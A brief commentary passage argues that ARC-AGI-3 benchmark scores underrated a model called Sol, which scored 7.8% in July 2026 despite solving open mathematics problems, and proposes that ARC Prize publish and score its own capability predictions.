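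ARC-AGI-3 scores have already failed to reflect an important advance. In July 2026, Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. The harness explains some of the low score, but anyone who used it to judge whether AI could do original research would have been badly misled.

Rapid progress on the benchmark since then makes a fairer test possible. ARC Prize could now publish which practical abilities it expects the top-scoring models to have within a year and which it expects them to lack, then count both its correct and incorrect predictions.
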